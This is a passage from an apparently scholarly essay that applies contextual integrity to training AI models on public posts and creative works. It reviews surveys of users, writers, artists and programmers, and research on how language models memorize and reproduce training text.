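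The flows that training creates depend largely on how narrowly the developer can limit the model. A hospital that trains a model solely for its own neurologists can specify the recipients and the use before training begins, and an ethics board can compare them with the terms on which patients gave their data. The developer of a general chatbot cannot specify either precisely when its crawler collects posts from the support forum.

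## What do people who post online expect to happen to their posts?

Whether training on a forum post breaks an entrenched norm depends partly on what the people who post there think others may do with their words. Researchers asked people about the reuse of openly available information well before chatbots existed, and respondents usually attached conditions to it. There is less evidence on AI training, and it comes mainly from a poll of Meta's users, commissioned by an opponent of Meta, and from an experiment about chatbot conversations.

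### How a vignette survey works

The simplest questions about privacy, such as how sensitive people consider their medical information or how much they worry about being tracked, leave out most of the five parameters. Two people may therefore answer differently only because one was picturing a doctor and the other an employer.

A factorial vignette survey supplies the missing details. The researcher writes a short scenario with gaps in it and lists the possible entries for each gap. A scenario about the support forum might read: "[A technology company / A university] copied your public posts in order to [train a chatbot / study depression]. You were [told / not told]." Software fills the gaps at random, and each respondent rates a series of the results. Nobody has to explain which details matter to them, because the researcher can estimate that from the ratings, using a model such as:

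rating = baseline + effect of recipient + effect of purpose + effect of notice + respondent's general leaning + noise

If scenarios with a university score six points higher, on average, than otherwise similar scenarios with a company, the estimated effect of the recipient is six points. Because the software chose the purpose independently of the recipient, this result does not depend on respondents assuming that universities have nobler purposes. The term for general leaning adjusts for respondents who rate everything harshly.

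Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, used this method with 569 respondents, varying who received information and what they used it for, to test two older ways of measuring attitudes to privacy. One asks people to rate types of information by sensitivity. The other, devised by the privacy scholar Alan Westin, sorts people into "fundamentalists", "pragmatists" and the "unconcerned". How well a scenario involving sensitive information met respondents' expectations depended heavily on the recipient and the use, and much less on the respondents' Westin category. Even the unconcerned judged that the scenarios, on average, failed to meet their privacy expectations, and people in all three categories largely agreed about what counted as a violation.

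That agreement matters because contextual integrity depends on shared norms. If the ratings had varied mainly with personal taste, it would be hard to argue that respondents were applying a common standard.

Martin and Nissenbaum also used their results to answer sceptics who argue that people care little about privacy because they profess concern but still join loyalty schemes and post freely on social networks. They replied that people adjust what they disclose to the circumstances, so one disclosure is little evidence of how they feel about other disclosures. By the same reasoning, a post on a public forum is good evidence that its writer accepted that people would read it, but much weaker evidence that she accepted any other use of it.

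### Public records and public places

The second study in the series, published in 2017, tested the public/private binary more directly. Martin and Nissenbaum chose types of information often found in American government records, such as voter registration, marital status, criminal standing and property ownership. They varied whom the information was about, who received it (a bank, an employer or a friend, for example) and where the recipient got it. The source might be the person concerned, a government record or a data broker (a company that trades in information about people).

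Respondents cared a good deal about the source of a fact. If the binary described how people think, the source would hardly matter, since the fact is the same and anyone may look it up. According to the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Privacy Papers for Policymakers 2016* (2017), a digest of research for legislators, respondents judged every scenario with a data broker as the immediate source to be inappropriate. Ease of access did not drive their judgements either. For example, they considered marital status easy to find out but still thought it was wrong to look it up in some circumstances. Respondents under 35 were more critical than older ones of using brokers or online government records instead of asking the person directly, which is some evidence against the idea that people who grew up online don't care about privacy.

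The third study, *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020), surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 people about tracking in public places. The line between public and private again did not predict what respondents found appropriate, and they again most disliked practices that involved data brokers. They also reacted much more to tracking described as revealing a place, such as home or work, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates, although coordinates can identify the same building. A survey about "training data" might similarly get milder answers than one about "what you wrote about your divorce".

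These results are strong evidence against the general claim that people stop caring about information once it is public. They are less informative about posts, because a blogger decides to publish, whereas nobody chooses to appear in a property register and most people have to walk down the street. A defender of the binary could accept all of Martin and Nissenbaum's findings and still maintain that deliberate publication is different.

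### Tweets in academic research

Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users. On average, respondents were 32 years old and had posted about 2,000 tweets. 62% said they had not known that researchers sometimes used their tweets (University of Colorado Boulder, 2018).

Many respondents were also mistaken about the rules. Penn State's *Your Tweets Are Somehow Worthy Of Scientific Study* notes that the user agreement covered such research, but 43% of respondents did not think researchers were allowed to use tweets without the author's permission. 65% thought researchers should not do so, whether or not it was allowed. Respondents' comfort with a study varied with who was conducting it, what it was about and how the researchers would publish the results.

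Fiesler and Proferes recruited their respondents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, so the percentages may not hold for Twitter users in general. They also told respondents at the start, accurately, that researchers usually do not inform the people whose tweets they use, which may have made respondents more likely to insist on permission. Even so, the survey shows that some people who have posted publicly thousands of times still believe researchers should ask before studying their posts. It does not show whether respondents would be stricter with a company building a chatbot.

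In 2021, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton used the vignette method to study Americans' comfort with research uses of social media data. Their design later became a model for research on chatbots.

### Chatbot conversations and the effect of consent

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapted that design for 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Its scenarios concerned private chatbot conversations, not public posts, but they included "training future AI models" as one of the purposes tested.

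In each scenario, somebody had shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied: the recipient, the recipient's location, the purpose, which conversations were involved, whether the respondent had been asked or told, whether the conversations were anonymized, and whether software had removed identifying details. There were 10,080 possible combinations. Each respondent rated 30 scenarios on a 100-point scale for how appropriate and how concerning they were, which gave 9,000 ratings of each kind.

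The baseline scenario included every safeguard. A hospital in the United States received all of someone's conversations to improve users' experience with AI, after asking for consent, and the conversations were anonymized and stripped of identifying details. The estimated appropriateness rating was 41.4, below the neutral point of 50. The table shows how much some changes to this scenario moved the rating.

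| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness, in points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| The person was not informed, instead of being asked for consent | −4.15 | Yes |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | Yes |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.36 | Yes |
| The person was informed, instead of being asked for consent | −0.37 | No |
| Purpose changed to training future AI models | −0.38 | No |
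| Recipient changed to a big technology company | +1.28 | No |

Tran and colleagues conclude that users care about procedural safeguards but not about who receives the data or why. The safeguards had detectable but small effects. Removing all three would lower the estimated rating from 41.4 to about 33.8, and the standard deviation across all ratings was 31. Telling people about the collection raised ratings about as much as asking for their consent, possibly because the scenario said only that the person was asked, not whether they agreed.

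The lack of any effect from recipient or purpose is surprising given Martin and Nissenbaum's results. It also counts against adding purpose as a sixth parameter, at least if ordinary judgement is the test. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may object to sharing chats regardless of who receives them, or may draw distinctions that the scenarios did not capture. Contextual integrity offers a more specific version of the first explanation. A recipient's identity matters most when only some recipients belong to the context, as when health information could go to a physician or an advertiser. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has not involved a hospital, a charity or an insurance company, so respondents may have seen every recipient on the list as an outsider.

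The same reasoning helps explain how 82% of these respondents could rate chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive when 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT. The two findings are consistent if telling a chatbot something doesn't mean accepting that others may have it too.

The order of the questions could also have influenced the ratings. Before seeing any scenarios, respondents answered general questions about their trust in websites and whether online companies collect too much information. Braunstein, Granka and Staddon, two of whom worked at Google, warn that direct questions about privacy can provoke an emotional reaction that exaggerates people's concern, and they propose asking indirectly instead. Tran and colleagues had expected average agreement of between 50 and 60 with such general statements, based on Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton's earlier results. The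 average was 74.9 for the statement that online companies collect too much personal information and 88.7 for the statement that privacy is important. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign of growing concern, though the two studies questioned different people.

The ratings probably do not apply to forum posts. People who post in public have accepted many recipients, rather than the single one a chatbot user has in mind, and respondents considered chats more sensitive than social media posts. The effect of being told is more likely to apply, since it also appears in people's reactions to research on tweets.

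### Meta's users and AI training

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on data from people in the European Union. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta promised to notify users, link to a form where they could object at any time, and leave out private messages. Meta argued that it was following Google and OpenAI, which had already used Europeans' data, and that a panel of EU privacy regulators had affirmed its original approach in December 2024.

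The material Meta planned to use was publicly available in the sense that developers usually intend. The Hamburg data protection authority (2025) explained that Meta would use posts, comments, photos, videos and captions whose visibility the user had not restricted, including all those from past years, though Meta said it would include only content from adults. The authority also warned that once Meta has used a post, an objection can keep it out of future training but cannot remove the influence it has already had.

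Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent to train AI on its users' data. OpenAI uses the same legal ground, and whether it applies depends partly on what users reasonably expect. The privacy group noyb, which had complained to several national regulators about Meta's plans, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% said they wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, and 27% had not heard of the plans (noyb, 2025).

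The poll addresses the question more directly than any of the academic studies, because it asked people about AI training on material they had posted themselves. But it comes from a party to the dispute. When noyb published the results, it had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action that it thought could be worth around €137 billion. The sample was large and described as representative, so the main doubts are about how to interpret the results.

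Asking whether people "want" a company to use their data is a demanding test. Most people would probably not say they want a supermarket to analyse its sales. People who don't mind Meta using their data, or who would agree if it asked politely or paid them, may still not want it to happen, and the headline figure does not separate them from people who strongly object.

Some of noyb's other claims go beyond its data. It says Meta made sure that fewer than half of users saw a warning, on the grounds that 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notice and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Others may well have seen a notice and forgotten it. noyb also estimates that about 68.5 million people in the EU never heard of the change. That is 25% of Meta's 274 million users there, not 27%, and the estimate assumes that awareness in the rest of the EU is the same as in Germany.

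Even if few people object, the figures on notices still make their silence weak evidence that they accept what Meta is doing. Most users do not remember hearing from the company, and the evidence is especially weak for the youngest, since only 21% of respondents aged 16 to 30 remembered being told.

### A protest on Bluesky

People who post online sometimes show their views through their actions rather than in surveys. At the start of 2026, the developers of the social network Bluesky released Attie, a tool that uses a language model to help people create custom feeds. Attie's account soon became the second most blocked on the network. Journalists attributed this to users' opposition to AI.

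Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, doubted that explanation. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 20 people who used Bluesky or Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and described to them seven possible uses of generative AI, including correcting a post's grammar, generating an image to go with it and summarising a feed. Few positions were simply for or against. Interviewees' views depended on the technology, how someone introduced it and what it was for, and the same person could weigh these differently from one scenario to the next.

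The protest and the interviews both concern tools inside a social network, so neither shows what these people think about training on their posts. People who choose a decentralized network may also care more about control than most people do, and 20 interviews cannot show how common a view is. The interviews are still a reason to be cautious about yes-or-no polls. Someone who blocked Attie might accept an AI spelling checker, and someone outside noyb's 7% might likewise accept some kinds of training and reject others.

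### Preferences, expectations and norms

Surveys can measure different things under similar names. A preference is what someone would like to happen. An expectation, in the plain sense, is what they think will happen. A norm is a shared standard for what is allowed, which entitles people to complain when somebody breaks it. The woman on the support forum might prefer that no company train on her post, expect that several will, and be unsure whether she has any right to object.

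Fiesler and Proferes's results show that people's preferences about how posts are used can differ from the norms they endorse. Of their respondents, 50.4% were somewhat or very comfortable with the idea of tweets being used in research, and only 20.5% were uncomfortable. Yet 65% thought researchers should not use tweets without permission. If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% of them must have been comfortable with the research and still thought it required permission. These views are compatible, just as someone may be happy to lend a neighbour their bicycle but still expect to be asked first.

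"Expectation" is the most troublesome of the three words because it can mean a prediction or a standard. A parent who tells a teenager "I expect you home by ten" is setting a standard. In their 2016 study, Martin and Nissenbaum asked whether scenarios met people's privacy expectations. In later studies, they asked whether the practices were appropriate, which is a better question for finding norms.

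The ambiguity also affects noyb's legal argument that the 27% who had not heard of Meta's plans could not have had reasonable expectations about them. If an expectation is a prediction, this seems right, but then the 73% who had heard presumably did expect Meta to train on their posts, and most of them still did not want it to. Any company could create such expectations by announcing its plans. If an expectation is a standard, an announcement changes expectations only once people come to see the practice as acceptable, and people who have never heard of a practice can still hold a standard that it breaks.

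That last possibility matters because so many respondents in these surveys do not know about the practices they are asked about. When they first learn of a practice from the question, they form their answer in a few seconds. That answer may still reflect a settled norm. Someone who thinks it is wrong to read other people's letters can object to a machine that reads through envelopes without having considered one before. But the answer might also change if respondents knew facts that the question left out, such as how rarely a model repeats any particular post, or that nobody can withdraw a post from a model that has already learned from it. Answers from people who already know about a practice are also hard to interpret, because those who no longer object may simply have given up.

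Nissenbaum holds that an investigator can discover whether a norm exists from evidence or from history, and surveys are one kind of evidence. Surveys support a fairly general norm. People who make information public still expect others to respect some conditions on its reuse, and they object most when the reuse is hidden or goes through a data broker. Evidence for a norm specifically about AI training is much weaker, and it is recent. Meta's training data includes posts from long before the company announced its plans, and a poll taken in 2025 cannot show what people would have said when they wrote those posts.

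## What do artists, writers and programmers expect, and does a theory of privacy cover their works?

Novelists, illustrators and programmers usually want strangers to find their work, unlike the woman on the support forum, who was writing for people with her illness. In most surveys of people who publish such work, the majority object to developers training on it without permission. Contextual integrity may not be able to explain what is wrong with such training, because a detective story or a sorting algorithm contains little or no information about a real person.

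### Who answered the surveys

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023 and reported "nearly universal opposition" to training without permission, as Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024) note in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*. *FicSim* (2025), a paper about a dataset of fan fiction, gives the figure as 96%. The question was about use without consent, so the result doesn't show how many members would refuse if a developer asked them. The guild exists to advance writers' interests, including financial ones, and its members probably care more about those interests than most writers do.

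In 2025 Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists in the UK and 74 people who work in publishing. The university's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59% of the novelists said they knew developers had trained models on their work without permission or payment. It also reports that 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income, for example through the loss of other work that supported their writing, and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. These answers describe what novelists believe has happened and what they fear, rather than what they would allow.

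*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) reports the most one-sided result. Of the 378 artists surveyed, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers recruited them through flyers at a convention and by asking artists they trusted to pass the survey on, and did not pay them. People with strong feelings are more likely to complete an unpaid survey, and artists who know one another may share opinions, so the true figures for the profession could be much lower.

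Artists were much more divided in an earlier survey by Lovato and colleagues (2024). *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed the answers of its 252 practising artists in the United States. Sixty saw AI only as a threat, 44 only as a positive development, and 55 as both. The rest were neutral on at least one question or rejected both descriptions. More than half were painters or photographers, and only six were illustrators, who may have more reason to fear losing commissions to an image generator.

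The British government received 11,512 responses when it consulted on copyright and AI between December 2024 and February 2025. About 10,000 people and organisations used its online form, and 88% chose to require developers to license the works they train on. Only 3% chose the government's preferred option, which would allow training unless the rights holder opted out, according to Birketts' *Copyright and AI training UK government consultation*. Another 7% wanted no change, and 0.5% wanted a broad exception for developers.

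Respondents to the consultation were self-selected, and it followed a campaign by the creative industries. The government attributed the result partly to the large number of individual creators who took part, while technology companies favoured the two exceptions (Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*). By March 2026 the government had stopped treating the opt-out as its preferred approach.

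Even a neutral invitation may not produce a balanced sample. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, advertised for queer artists with "positive or negative" attitudes to generative AI. The 15 artists they interviewed in 2024 rated how much they liked it at an average of 2.13 on a five-point scale. Together, the surveys support the claim that many creators object to training without permission, but they don't support a precise percentage.

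### Five different complaints

Creators often summarise their demands as "consent, credit and compensation". Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 to defend the cultural property of Indigenous peoples. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues examined each demand separately in interviews with seven artists and designers, six writers and seven programmers. They recruited the 20 interviewees through personal contacts and the freelancing site Fiverr.

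Almost all wanted developers to ask for their consent. The exceptions were employees who thought their work belonged to their employer. One software engineer pointed out that staff could hardly refuse if their company decided to train on their code. Consent may also go out of date. Another engineer was fairly comfortable with training while coding tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects.

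The interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted credit. Some wanted recognition, while others thought nobody would know their names anyway. Several preferred anonymity because they could not control what users would make. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group generated images with a model trained on his work. An acknowledgement would make that worse, since it would attach his name to the model.

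All 20 of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees wanted payment, although many employees considered their salary sufficient while they kept their jobs. Gero and colleagues found that payment mattered most to writers who lived on their creative work. Other writers would exempt non-profit developers, or cared more about whether the developer showed respect for the writing. Interviewees in both studies also treated some works differently from others. A product designer in Kyi and colleagues' study did not mind AI models being trained on designs he made for his employer, but would be angry if they were trained on his personal projects.

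Imitation of style is a separate complaint, because a model can imitate a novelist without copying any sentences. A romance novelist told Gero and colleagues that her favourite novel had shaped one of her own, but that the influence had passed through her. She would accept her books influencing a writer who appreciated them in the same way, but she expected ChatGPT to mimic her poorly.

The last complaint is about competition, and consent does the least to resolve it. A model trained without one illustrator's drawings would compete with her almost as effectively as one trained on them, even if every artist in the dataset had agreed and been paid. She may reasonably object to losing commissions this way, but her objection is to what the model can do, regardless of whose drawings it learned from.

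### Creators who accept or welcome training

Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 writers in the United States and Canada. They sought a varied group, recruiting through their own contacts and on forums for writers who use AI. Six felt ambivalent or positive about training because they believed others should be free to learn from their work. A professional novelist who had never used a language model was delighted to have had "an influence on the way this machine thinks". The novelist still expected developers to pay for expertise, as NASA would.

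Writers from similar backgrounds sometimes disagreed. Two whose racial identities are under-represented in literature wanted developers to include their work in training data, so that models would reflect more kinds of people. A Black writer feared that models would instead blend such work into art with no racial identity, which would benefit white people in power. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), by contrast, found that queer and disabled fiction writers uniformly regarded any use of a language model as plagiarism.

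Some people accept training because they see it as ordinary influence. One respondent to a survey by Arts Law, an Australian legal service for artists, said that artists have always drawn on each other's work and saw no need for payment when any one artist's contribution was small. But 75% of respondents thought developers should pay (Arts Law's *Answering the AI Question*). Some artists would contribute their work even though they worry about AI. Among the 252 American artists, the most common set of views was that AI is both a threat and useful, that developers should disclose what they train on, that artists own the results, and that the respondent would donate work for free. Answers varied so much that only 18 people held all of these views.

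Programmers have a longer tradition of giving work away. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 people familiar with code-generating models, most of them researchers. Asked in an open question what ethical sourcing should involve, 15 mentioned licensing or copyright, six consent and three paying the people who wrote the code. Elsewhere in the survey, two participants said they did not care about sources as long as the code worked.

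Six of the 32 had asked to have their code removed from The Stack, a large public dataset for training such models. Xu and colleagues emailed 50 people who had made this request, and 12% replied, compared with 3.3% in earlier rounds of invitations. Three of the six wanted model developers to ask before using code instead of waiting for objections. One would exclude even code under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, unless its author had volunteered it for training.

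Xu and colleagues' respondents mentioned payment three times, while everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed agreed that they should be paid. The questions may partly explain the difference. Xu and colleagues left respondents to raise payment themselves, but Kyi and colleagues asked about it directly, and people often agree that they should be paid once somebody brings it up.

### Does a novel have a data subject?

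Contextual integrity concerns personal information, so each of its norms specifies a subject, the person whom the information is about. Most novels and nearly all code have no such subject. Read narrowly, then, contextual integrity does not cover these works, and objections to training on them belong to copyright and fairness. The words most creators use support this reading. Taylor and colleagues' interviewees called training "stealing", "theft", "scummy" and "nasty", and only one called it an "invasion of privacy". Goetze, a scholar whom Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein cite, regards unauthorised commercial training on artists' work as a theft of labour, which would be wrong even if the artists had revealed nothing about anyone.

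Copying protected expression without the rights holder's permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies. In the United States, the main exception is fair use, which depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California decided in June 2025 that training a language model on books was fair use, but that fair use did not excuse the company for building a permanent library from pirated copies. The judge did not need to consider whom the books described or what norms their authors and readers shared, which are the first things to consider under contextual integrity. Copyright also gives a claim to the rights holder, who may be a publisher, but not to somebody who is merely described in the book.

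The wide answer is that communities of artists, writers and programmers also have norms about how works may travel, and that these norms operate like transmission principles. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) argues that researchers and fans who reused creators' work had long followed such norms, and that AI developers sidestepped them. One of Taylor and colleagues' interviewees gave an example from fan art. Artists there condemn "tracing", or copying another person's drawing directly, but some publish template drawings called bases for others to trace. Anyone can view either kind of drawing, so the norm depends on what the artist offered it for:

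(subject: nobody; sender: the artist; recipient: other fan artists; information type: a drawing; transmission principle: look and learn, but do not trace)

Licences state such conditions in writing. A photographer can use a Creative Commons licence to let anyone copy a picture on condition that they name her, or that they don't use it commercially. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (2022) quotes a user of COCO, a dataset for training image-recognition models, who noticed that most of its pictures seemed to carry terms that the dataset's own distribution terms did not uphold. Writers may also have a recipient in mind. Gero and colleagues' interviewees always meant a human when they spoke of an "audience" or a "reader".

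The wide answer is difficult because rules govern the flow of many kinds of information. A company guards its recipes and a school locks away next week's exam paper, but leaking the exam paper violates nobody's privacy. If an information flow needs no subject, the theory no longer distinguishes privacy from other kinds of propriety.

It seems possible to use the method of contextual integrity without treating these works as a matter of privacy. Nissenbaum favours entrenched norms because they embody a compromise, and this reason applies whether or not the information is personal. The fan artists' rule about tracing is also a compromise, between learning from others and protecting their effort. An evaluator could presume in the rule's favour, ask whether training serves the purposes of fan art better, and describe any breach as a wrong to artists.

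### A memoir

Gero et al. interviewed someone whose colleague had written a nonfiction book that included accounts of assault. The interviewee was disturbed that the colleague's words about the attacker now persisted in models trained on the book, and called this a "literal haunting". Even on the narrow answer, contextual integrity covers this book, because both the writer and the attacker are subjects of the information in it.

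That does not establish a violation. The writer offered her account to anyone who bought or borrowed the book, and she would expect reviewers to summarise it and students to discuss it. Deliberate publication to strangers is about the strongest case for treating information as either public or private. The more specific worry is that a model may separate what she wrote from the circumstances in which she wrote it. The interviewee who spoke of haunting worried about this happening to their own writing, some of which came from throughout their gender transitions. They were comfortable with people reading the old pieces online, where the dates were visible, but feared that somebody could use a model's undated version against their community.

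A memoir also shows why copyright cannot replace a theory of privacy. If a publisher licensed one for training with the author's consent and paid her generously, her demands would be met, but her former husband, who appears in half the chapters, would have had no say. He probably had no say in the book either, though readers generally accept that memoirists write about their families. The question for contextual integrity is whether that acceptance extends to a model that can answer questions about him.

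### A fan-fiction archive

Fan fiction is harder to classify. Its characters are invented, usually by someone else, but a story can reveal a lot about its author. Many fans write under pseudonyms, and some first come out as queer under those names. A model that helped someone connect a pseudonym to a legal name would threaten privacy in the ordinary sense. The narrow answer covers this danger but none of the fans' other objections.

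Fans have debated those other norms for decades. Marsh and Lerner (2023), in *Privacy Norms of Transformative Fandom*, analysed 62 essays and discussion threads from 2006 to 2022, with 1,609 comments. Nearly all of this material predates ChatGPT, so it is useful evidence of what fans thought before they were angry with AI companies. The sample over-represents people who like debating etiquette, and Marsh and Lerner selected essays that were already widely shared.

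Some of the fans thought anyone may link to a public post, while others thought people should ask the author before linking to an emotional post from ten years ago. Most saw no problem with linking to a story, since its author presumably wanted readers. But almost all agreed that nobody should repost a whole story on another archive, even with the author's name on it. Some objected even when a volunteer project moved stories from a dying website to the Archive of Our Own, the main fan-run archive, after trying to contact the authors.

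That norm gives the wide answer a definite rule to apply. Publishing a dataset that contains complete stories is close to reposting them, and *FicSim* reports fans' dismay at finding fan fiction in Common Crawl. The norm is less relevant to a weight update, which by itself does not show the story to anyone.

Other customs bear on training more directly. Fans describe their community as a gift economy, in which people share stories freely and receive comments and a sense of belonging. Crawlers don't leave comments, but many human readers don't either, and fans disagreed about whether readers are obliged to. The norm against making money from the stories is firmer. The Daily Dot quotes a writer who was indignant that fans may never sell their stories while a developer could use them for profit. In late 2024, the owner of a for-profit website copied hundreds of stories from the archive and used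 AI to produce covers, summaries and audio versions, which led more fans to hide their work from the public (*New currents*).

One commenter on a forum run by the archive's parent organisation objected that fan writers also build on other people's work without permission, so they are badly placed to call training theft (Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI*). This is a good argument against fans who rely on copyright, and stricter enforcement might endanger their own stories. It is weaker against fans who appeal to their community's customs, which have always allowed transformation and discouraged profit. The archive distinguishes between uses of AI, since it acted against scraping but agreed to host stories that fans write with AI.

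FicSim respected these customs. The archive permits academics to collect metadata, but FicSim also contacted each author individually, explained the project and let authors withdraw their stories later. That was manageable for a small research dataset, but a developer collecting trillions of tokens could hardly do the same.

### A licensed code repository

The narrow answer covers little in a code repository beyond the names and email addresses that programmers leave in it. The wide answer fits code easily, because the licence file sets out the transmission principle. The MIT licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they keep the copyright notice. A "copyleft" licence also requires anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms, which is a written form of reciprocity.

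*The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) argues that training on copyleft code goes against the will of some programmers, who added a legal clause to keep their work and anything derived from it free. An AI developer may answer that if training is fair use, the developer needs no licence and can ignore the clause. That could settle the legal dispute, but the developer still took the code without accepting the stated condition on which the programmers shared it. Under the wide answer, this breaches an entrenched norm whether or not a court would enforce it.

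MIT-licensed code is a harder case for objectors. A programmer who chose that licence allowed anyone, including companies, to do almost anything with the code. Xu and colleagues' respondent replied that people had released such code before language models were widespread. The same is true of old forum posts, but forum members never gave a general permission. Programmers may not have thought hard about the permission they gave. *DevLicOps* (2025) cites a survey in which only 68 of 574 developers had any formal training in copyright law or the legal implications of code-generating models. Even so, it seems unfair to hold a company to a condition that the programmer could have written down and didn't. The licence does require copies to include the copyright notice, and a model that reproduces the code without it violates that condition.

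## What changes when a model memorizes a text and repeats it?

A model that reproduces MIT-licensed code without its copyright notice omits the one thing the programmer asked people to keep. A model that repeats a post from the support forum may also leave out the writer's nickname, the date and the replies, although no licence requires them. How serious these omissions are depends partly on how often models repeat their training data. Researchers were measuring this before ChatGPT existed, and they still disagree about what to count as repetition.

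### What counts as memorization

Memorization is a property of a model's weights. Extraction means getting a memorized text out of the model, usually on purpose, and some memorized texts resist every attempt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, proposed a definition that anyone with the training data can test. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if:

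- the training data contain a string p, k tokens long, followed immediately by s; and
- the model, given p, produces exactly s when it always chooses the most probable next token.

In their example, a dataset contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is given the first four words and produces the number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

Always choosing the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, makes the test repeatable, but chatbots usually choose partly at random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. The chance that a model produces a given continuation in one attempt is the product of the chances it gives to each token in turn:

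p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(last token | everything before it)

This product shrinks quickly. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 0.99 per token, p is about 60%. Someone who tries n times will obtain the text at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

so when p is 0.5%, a 95% chance of success takes about 580 attempts.

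Hayes and colleagues give the example of a passage from the training data of Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy decoding reproduced the passage for 36 tokens, then produced a different word and did not return to the passage, so the older test would have recorded no memorization. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation, and 17 attempts would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone looking for a phone number can make use of several attempts, because they can check each number by calling it.

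A high probability may also mean only that a text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by comparing training text with similar text that the model could not have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after training ended. When they asked for only 10 tokens, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly continued 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but the expected rate for unseen passages was 1.84%. Predictability could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Short matches are weak evidence of memorization on their own, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has memorized a phone number.

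Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also require that somebody could obtain the text in practice. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a recent novel by the same author and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% of it would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A person making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to obtain a passage with a probability of 10^−21 on each attempt. Contextual integrity gives a reason to care mainly about what people can obtain, because a text that nobody could ever retrieve has not passed to anyone.

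Courts face a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it had output. That year, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI developers in several copyright cases, although he had no clients as of July 2026.

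### From GPT-Neo to whole novels

Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-Neo, a family of models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. They over-sampled duplicated text, so their trends are more informative than their absolute rates. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. The models were also more likely to reproduce passages that occurred more often in the training data, and rarely reproduced those that occurred only a few times. Longer prompts also made extraction more likely, with the largest model completing 33% of passages when it had 50 tokens of context and 65% when it had 450.

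To check that larger models were not just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older model family trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

Carlini and colleagues expected memorization to get worse as models grew, unless developers acted to prevent it. Since then, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that newer Llama models had typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size. But memorization rates in Google's Gemma models fell from version to version. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model designed to protect privacy, attributes this to changes in architecture and training.

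Memorization also varies widely between books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 as a whole, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced the entire book almost exactly. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta over Llama, the figure was below 0.4% in every model tested.

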